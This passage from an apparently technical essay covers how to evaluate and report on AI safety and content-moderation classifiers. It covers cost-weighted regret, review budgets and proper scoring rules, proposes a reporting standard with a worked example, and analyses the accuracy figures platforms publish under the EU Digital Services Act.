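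The operator can also use the shares to decide which conversations people should review. Suppose c is 0.1 and a human review adds a loss of 0.03 on the same scale. Review has a lower expected loss than letting a conversation through if the chance of harm is above 3.3% (0.03/0.9), and a lower expected loss than blocking it if the chance is below 70% (1 − 0.03/0.1). The operator should therefore block conversations with a harm label, send the unanswered ones to reviewers and let the rest through. This is Chow's rule with unequal losses for the two kinds of error. The shares hold only at the prevalence in the test, so an operator whose traffic contains less harm would have to recalculate them.

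### When review time is fixed

Regret treats each decision as independent of the others. A team that can read exactly K conversations a day faces a different problem, since reading one means skipping another. If P conversations are harmful and the team finds TP of them, it has K − TP false alarms and P − TP misses. The total cost is

c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP.

Only TP depends on the classifier, so the best classifier is the one that puts the most harmful conversations among its top K, however false positives and false negatives are weighted. Flores and colleagues therefore accept precision and recall among the top K for this use, provided at least K items are worth acting on.

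If K varies, a measure of ranking such as AUC becomes more attractive. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares two models, one with the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67) and the other with the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). If operators treat the scores as probabilities and set the threshold equal to the cost, the model with the better Brier score has the lower expected loss, 0.231 against 0.328. If they use the cost to decide what share of items to flag, the model with the better AUC has the lower expected loss, 0.188 against 0.248, because it ranks items well even though its scores are poor probabilities.

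Traub and colleagues object on similar grounds to using the Brier score to judge how well a classifier chooses which answers to withhold. Withholding the least confident answers requires only a good ranking, while the Brier score also penalises poor calibration.

### When people disagree about the label

Under a proper scoring rule, a classifier gets its best expected score by reporting its honest probability for the label it is scored against. If that label is a majority vote, the classifier does best by reporting the probability that most people will call the text harmful. Suppose three of five people call a text harmful. Under squared error, a classifier that reports 60% gets a penalty of 0.16 against the majority label, and one that reports 100% gets none, although two people disagreed.

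Scoring the report against each person's label and averaging the results avoids this. If a share h of people would call the text harmful, the expected penalty is

(q − h)² + h(1 − h),

by the same algebra as before, so the best report is h. In the example, reporting 60% now gives 0.24 and reporting 100% gives 0.40. No report can do better than 0.24, so the evaluator should compare a classifier's score with that figure instead of zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* treats medical outcomes in much the same way, as draws from an underlying probability that is the best possible prediction.

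This suits value classifiers particularly well. On 339 of the 1,000 texts in Chetvergov and colleagues' test, only one of the two people chose the reference value. Scoring against both people's choices would reward a model for dividing its probability between the two values. The test currently gives full credit for one value and none for the other.

The method is riskier when a text has a right answer under a written policy but many people miss it. Suppose only two in five annotators recognise a coded threat. A classifier that reports a 95% chance of a violation would have an expected penalty of 0.54, while one that reports 40% would have 0.24, so the rule would reward predicting the annotators' mistakes. For such texts, it is better to have specialists apply the policy and score the classifier against their decision.

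## What should a report on a safety or value classifier state?

An operator can work out whether a classifier is worth using from four numbers. Two describe the operator's own situation: c, the cost of a false alarm when a miss costs 1 − c, and π, the prevalence of harm in its traffic. The other two are the classifier's recall r and false-positive rate f. The expected regret per item is

c(1 − π)f + (1 − c)π(1 − r).

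An evaluator can't know every reader's c and π, but can report r and f. Readers also need to judge whether r and f would hold for their own traffic, which depends on the test items, the reference labels, and how partial matches and missing answers were handled. Most of the standard below is based on these two needs.

### A short standard

1. The decision the classifier serves, such as blocking, choosing what people review, or counting. The costs of errors depend on it, and so does what happens to an unanswered item.
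2. The source of the test items and the number removed, with reasons. Classifiers often do badly on the removed items.
3. Who set the reference labels, and whether they saw the classifier's output, which tends to pull their labels towards it.
4. The matching rule, with exact-match and any-match figures and the score that guessing would get.
5. Coverage for each class. The headline figure should count unanswered items as errors, because otherwise a classifier could raise it by declining hard items.
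6. The threshold, fixed before testing, and the data used to choose it. A threshold tuned on the test items gives a figure that users can't expect to reproduce.
7. Recall at a stated false-positive rate, because two classifiers with the same F1 can catch very different amounts of harm once false alarms are limited.
8. Results for each category, with the number of items and a confidence interval. An average can hide a rare harm that the classifier nearly always misses.
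9. Precision at the prevalence expected in use, which is usually far below that of the test.
10. A proper score, such as the Brier score, if the classifier returns probabilities. If it returns only labels, regret at one or more stated costs is more informative.
11. The output and reference label for every item, so that a reader who disagrees with a convention can apply another.

Researchers who use a value classifier to count how often values appear also need to know how often it assigned each value and how often that value appears in the reference labels. They need both rates for each group they compare, because a classifier can get the overall rates right and still understate the differences between groups.

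### The worked example, filled in

Suppose an operator plans to block every conversation with a harm label, show the user a message suited to the category, and let unanswered conversations through. It considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm (c = 0.1) and expects 1% of its traffic to be harmful. These details and the entries on removals, labels and the threshold are invented. The other figures follow from the table of 1,000 conversations, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

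| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Block on any harm label, with a message for the category; let unanswered conversations through |
| Test items | 1,000 conversations, with extra harmful ones so that 200 are harmful; none removed |
| Reference labels | Two people per conversation, who did not see the output; a third settled disagreements |
| Headline accuracy (correct category, unanswered counted as errors) | 86.2% (83.9–88.2%) |
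| Accuracy if any harm label counts | 87.9% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 62.1% for the correct category, 63.5% for any harm label |
| Accuracy from labelling everything safe | 80.0% |
| Coverage | 95.1% |
| Threshold | The developer's default, fixed before the test |
| Recall of harm | 79.5% (73.4–84.5%) |
| False-positive rate | 6.25% (4.8–8.1%) |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 11.4% |
| Regret at c = 0.1 and 1% prevalence | 0.0080, compared with 0.0090 for blocking nothing |
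| Outputs | A file with the output and reference label for each conversation |

Here "guessing" means giving each label, or no answer, as often as the classifier did, but at random. The results for each category are:

| Category | Items | Coverage | Recall | Precision | Labels assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 800 | 96.3% | 90.0% (87.7–91.9%) | 97.0% (95.6–98.0%) | 742 |
| Fraud | 150 | 93.3% | 80.0% (72.9–85.6%) | 69.8% (62.5–76.1%) | 172 |
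| Self-harm | 40 | 85.0% | 50.0% (35.2–64.8%) | 57.1% (40.9–72.0%) | 35 |
| Weapons | 10 | 70.0% | 20.0% (5.7–51.0%) | 100% (34.2–100%) | 2 |

For this operator, the classifier is barely better than blocking nothing, though a reader who saw only its 92.4% accuracy under the most lenient scoring of these outputs would probably expect it to be useful. If the true false-positive rate were 8.1%, the top of its interval, regret would rise to 0.0099 and the operator would do better without the classifier.

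Varying the false-positive rate across its interval changes regret by 0.0033, while varying recall across its interval changes it by 0.0010. The operator would therefore learn more about whether to use the classifier at all by testing it on more safe conversations than on more harmful ones.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and other intermediaries to publish figures on their automated moderation. Under Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated tools. The article exempts micro and small enterprises unless they run a very large platform.

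Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that "accuracy" was too vague a term for this purpose. Literal accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare, and the law did not specify the test data or the source of the correct answers. They warned that this left room for deficient reporting.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) fixed part of the problem by introducing reporting templates that apply from July 2025. Platforms now have to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system and explain how they calculated the figures. The largest platforms also have to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

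The instructions require platforms to report the three measures "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this excludes everything the classifier didn't remove, so there are no false negatives or true negatives. Recall is then always 100%, and accuracy equals precision. A platform has to include other content to calculate a meaningful recall, and the instructions don't specify which.

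The table below compares the templates with the standard. The last column covers Flores and colleagues' advice on choosing a measure for yes-or-no decisions, and a dash marks matters outside its scope.

| Item | EU templates | Flores and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Required | The starting point |
| Removed items, reference labels | Only within a general account of the method | – |
| Matching rule, unanswered items | Not specified | – |
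| Threshold | General description of settings | Depends on the cost of errors |
| Recall at a stated false-positive rate | Recall required, false-positive rate optional | Recall among the top K, if review slots are limited |
| Category results with intervals | By system and language, not by type of harm; no intervals | – |
| Precision at expected prevalence | Precision required, and a separate measure of exposure | Assumes the same prevalence in test and use |
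| Proper score or regret | Not specified | Brier score or log loss if costs are uncertain, net benefit if they are known |
| Outputs for each item | Not required | – |

The exposure measure requires platforms to estimate how much illegal or rule-breaking content users see, for example as a share of all views. A reader could combine this with recall and the false-positive rate to estimate precision in ordinary traffic, but the instructions list the false-positive rate only as one of several optional examples. Requiring that rate would add one number per system.

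### What the platforms' figures imply

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms, covering the second half of 2025. If a platform's accuracy a, precision p and recall r all come from the same set of items, they determine the share of those items that broke the rules:

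π = (1 − a) / (1 − 2r + r/p).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures, some of which appear to be rounded to whole percentages.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
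| YouTube ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The platforms seem to have tested their systems on very different mixtures of violating and acceptable content. YouTube's accuracy for user content is almost the same as a system that removed nothing would get on the same items. TikTok's accuracy is lower than YouTube's, but a system that removed nothing would get only about 4% on TikTok's mixture. Ranking the platforms by accuracy would therefore be meaningless.

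Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of yes-or-no decisions. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy must be at least 89.6%, even if there are no true negatives, but the reported accuracy is lower. Snapchat may have used different samples for the three measures, or averaged them over several systems in different ways.

TikTok's recall in the table probably measures the share of its enforcement that was automatic, rather than the share of all violations that its software caught. Social Media Today reports from TikTok's own account that automation acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". These match the recall and precision in the table. TikTok can't count violations that nobody noticed, so "all violating content" presumably means the content it acted on.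 If so, a violation that both the software and the moderators missed would not lower the 93.8%.

Six months earlier, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a post announcing its previous transparency report, gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% without a description of how it was measured. The fall to 91.8% could reflect worse moderation or just a new definition of accuracy.

A pooled figure needs a breakdown by category because errors in a small category barely change it. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook automatically removed 19.3 million posts and other pieces of unpaid content in the EU in the first half of 2025. Spam made up 56% of these removals, and violence and incitement 0.4%. If every automated removal for violence and incitement had been a mistake, overall precision would have been at most 0.4 percentage points lower than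 if all of them had been right.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also puts "enforcement precision", a measure of over-enforcement, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures are global, while the 96% and 97% in the table come from EU reports on automated systems in an earlier period. Meta doesn't explain on the overview page how it judges whether a decision was right, so the two sets of figures can't be reconciled.

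The European Commission says the common format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, but comparing their accuracy will take more than that. Appeals data helps only a little with this. The Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) that platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. However, users mostly appeal against restrictions on their own content, and many never appeal, so reversals give little information about missed harm.

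### Reporting practice in research

Goehausen and Sousa already follow parts of the standard. They limit false alarms to 1%, because they expect users to start ignoring the detector above that rate. They give a confidence interval for every main figure, mark datasets with fewer than 200 samples, and treat a rival's result as a tie if it falls inside their own interval. They also report that flagging every sample would give an F1 of 84.4%, as a baseline for their pooled F1 of 97.4%.

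Their paper is less clear about how they set the threshold. They write in one passage that they chose it on separate validation data, and in another that they searched for it on the same held-out predictions that they then scored. With 12,111 samples and a single threshold, the difference is probably small. It could matter in a test with a few hundred items, which is why, under the standard, a report should state which data were used to set the threshold.

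Cruz Filho and colleagues set aside 600 harmless prompts, many of which resemble violations, to measure false alarms, because their other test sets contained only harmful prompts. Their smallest generative model wrongly flagged 23 of the 600 (3.8%, confidence interval 2.6–5.7%), and the much larger model that had labelled its training data wrongly flagged 29 (4.8%, confidence interval 3.4–6.9%). The intervals overlap too much to tell which model raises fewer false alarms.

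The history of JudgeSense is a good argument for releasing the data behind a score. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after review. In that version, the right answer came first in every comparison of two answers, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have scored perfectly. One prompt also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". Nobody could have found either flaw from an average score, but both are easy to see in the items. The new version comes with a full log of the judges' decisions.

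### Who can check the figures?

The results of a classifier that assigns one label per item fit in a small table. The 20 inner cells of the worked example's table are enough to recalculate every accuracy, precision, recall and F1 figure given for that example. If a classifier assigns several labels per item, the report needs a row for each item, because a table of totals doesn't show which labels occurred together. Reporting probabilities also requires a row for each item.

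Private conversations and instructions for weapons shouldn't be published. An evaluator can leave out the text and publish each item's number, reference labels, classifier output and score. Others can then recalculate the results, though they can't check whether the reference labels are right. Publishing the items a live safety classifier misses could also help attackers, so it may be better to share the full data only with outside auditors.

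Platforms already publish a great deal of data that can't be used to judge whether their moderation decisions were right. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million records of moderation decisions for one half-year from the EU's public database, but the records don't include the moderated content. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* makes the general point that counts of an automated system's actions can't show its mistakes, and that evaluation needs human judgement.

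Zornetta (2026) argues that platform disclosures are meaningful only if they can be independently verified, and sees the audits required by Article 37 of the DSA as one of the law's most significant innovations. An auditor could draw a fresh sample, have people label it without seeing the platform's decisions, and recalculate the published figures. Recalculating the figures would provide much stronger evidence than checking that the platform had filled in every field.

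### What the standard costs

Stating all this makes a report only slightly longer, since the completed example fits in two tables. Finding enough examples of rare harms is harder. To measure a recall near 80% to within about ten points for one category of harm, an evaluator needs around 60 harmful items in that category. If 1% of traffic is harmful and one harmful conversation in 20 concerns weapons, the evaluator would have to sample about 120,000 conversations at random to find 60 harmful ones about weapons.

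Pinterest's method of measuring prevalence can avoid this problem. Dobi and colleagues use a risk score to sample suspicious content more often, then weight each item to correct for its chance of selection. Every item has some chance of selection, so the sample can still include content that the risk score misses.

Unequal weights make a sample less informative, so Dobi and colleagues report an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 900 items have a weight of 1 and 100 have a weight of 10, the effective size is about 330 instead of 1,000. An evaluator who samples this way should report both numbers. If a category still has only ten items, it is better to publish the wide interval than to hide the lack of data by merging the category into a larger one.

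Results scored under a new convention also can't be compared directly with older ones. The best solution is to rescore the old outputs, which is possible only if someone kept them. Otherwise, the evaluator can report one round of results under both conventions, so readers can see how much of a change comes from scoring. TikTok could have done this when its published accuracy fell from 99.2% to 91.8%.

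A longer report also gives a developer more figures to choose from in an announcement. Suppose a classifier has the same true recall in ten categories, and each estimate has a standard error of five points. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be almost eight points too high. A developer can remove most of this freedom by naming the headline figure, and the decision it will inform, before the test. The developer could still choose an easy test, so the source of the test items should appear beside the headline figure.

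### When does a lenient figure belong beside the strict one?

A lenient figure is worth reporting when it reflects how the classifier will be used. The 87.9% in the completed example belongs there because the operator blocks on any harm label, and the 86.2% belongs there because blocked users see a message that depends on the category. Selective accuracy, along with the share of conversations that people have to review, would belong in the report of a service that sends them the conversations its classifier leaves unlabeled. For a tool that suggests three values to a human annotator, it makes sense to report how often the right value is among the three.

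Lenient figures are also useful when strict ones are hard to interpret. For example, accuracy for each policy would have made the 46.3% exact-match score of OpenAI's larger safeguard model much easier to understand. When annotators disagree about labels, an any-match figure can show how many apparent mistakes match at least one annotator's label.

In each case, the evaluator should compute the strict and lenient figures from the same outputs and report them together, each with its own chance level. The evaluator should also state what use justifies the lenient figure. The 92.4% isn't useful to the operator in the example because it excludes unanswered conversations, which this operator lets through.
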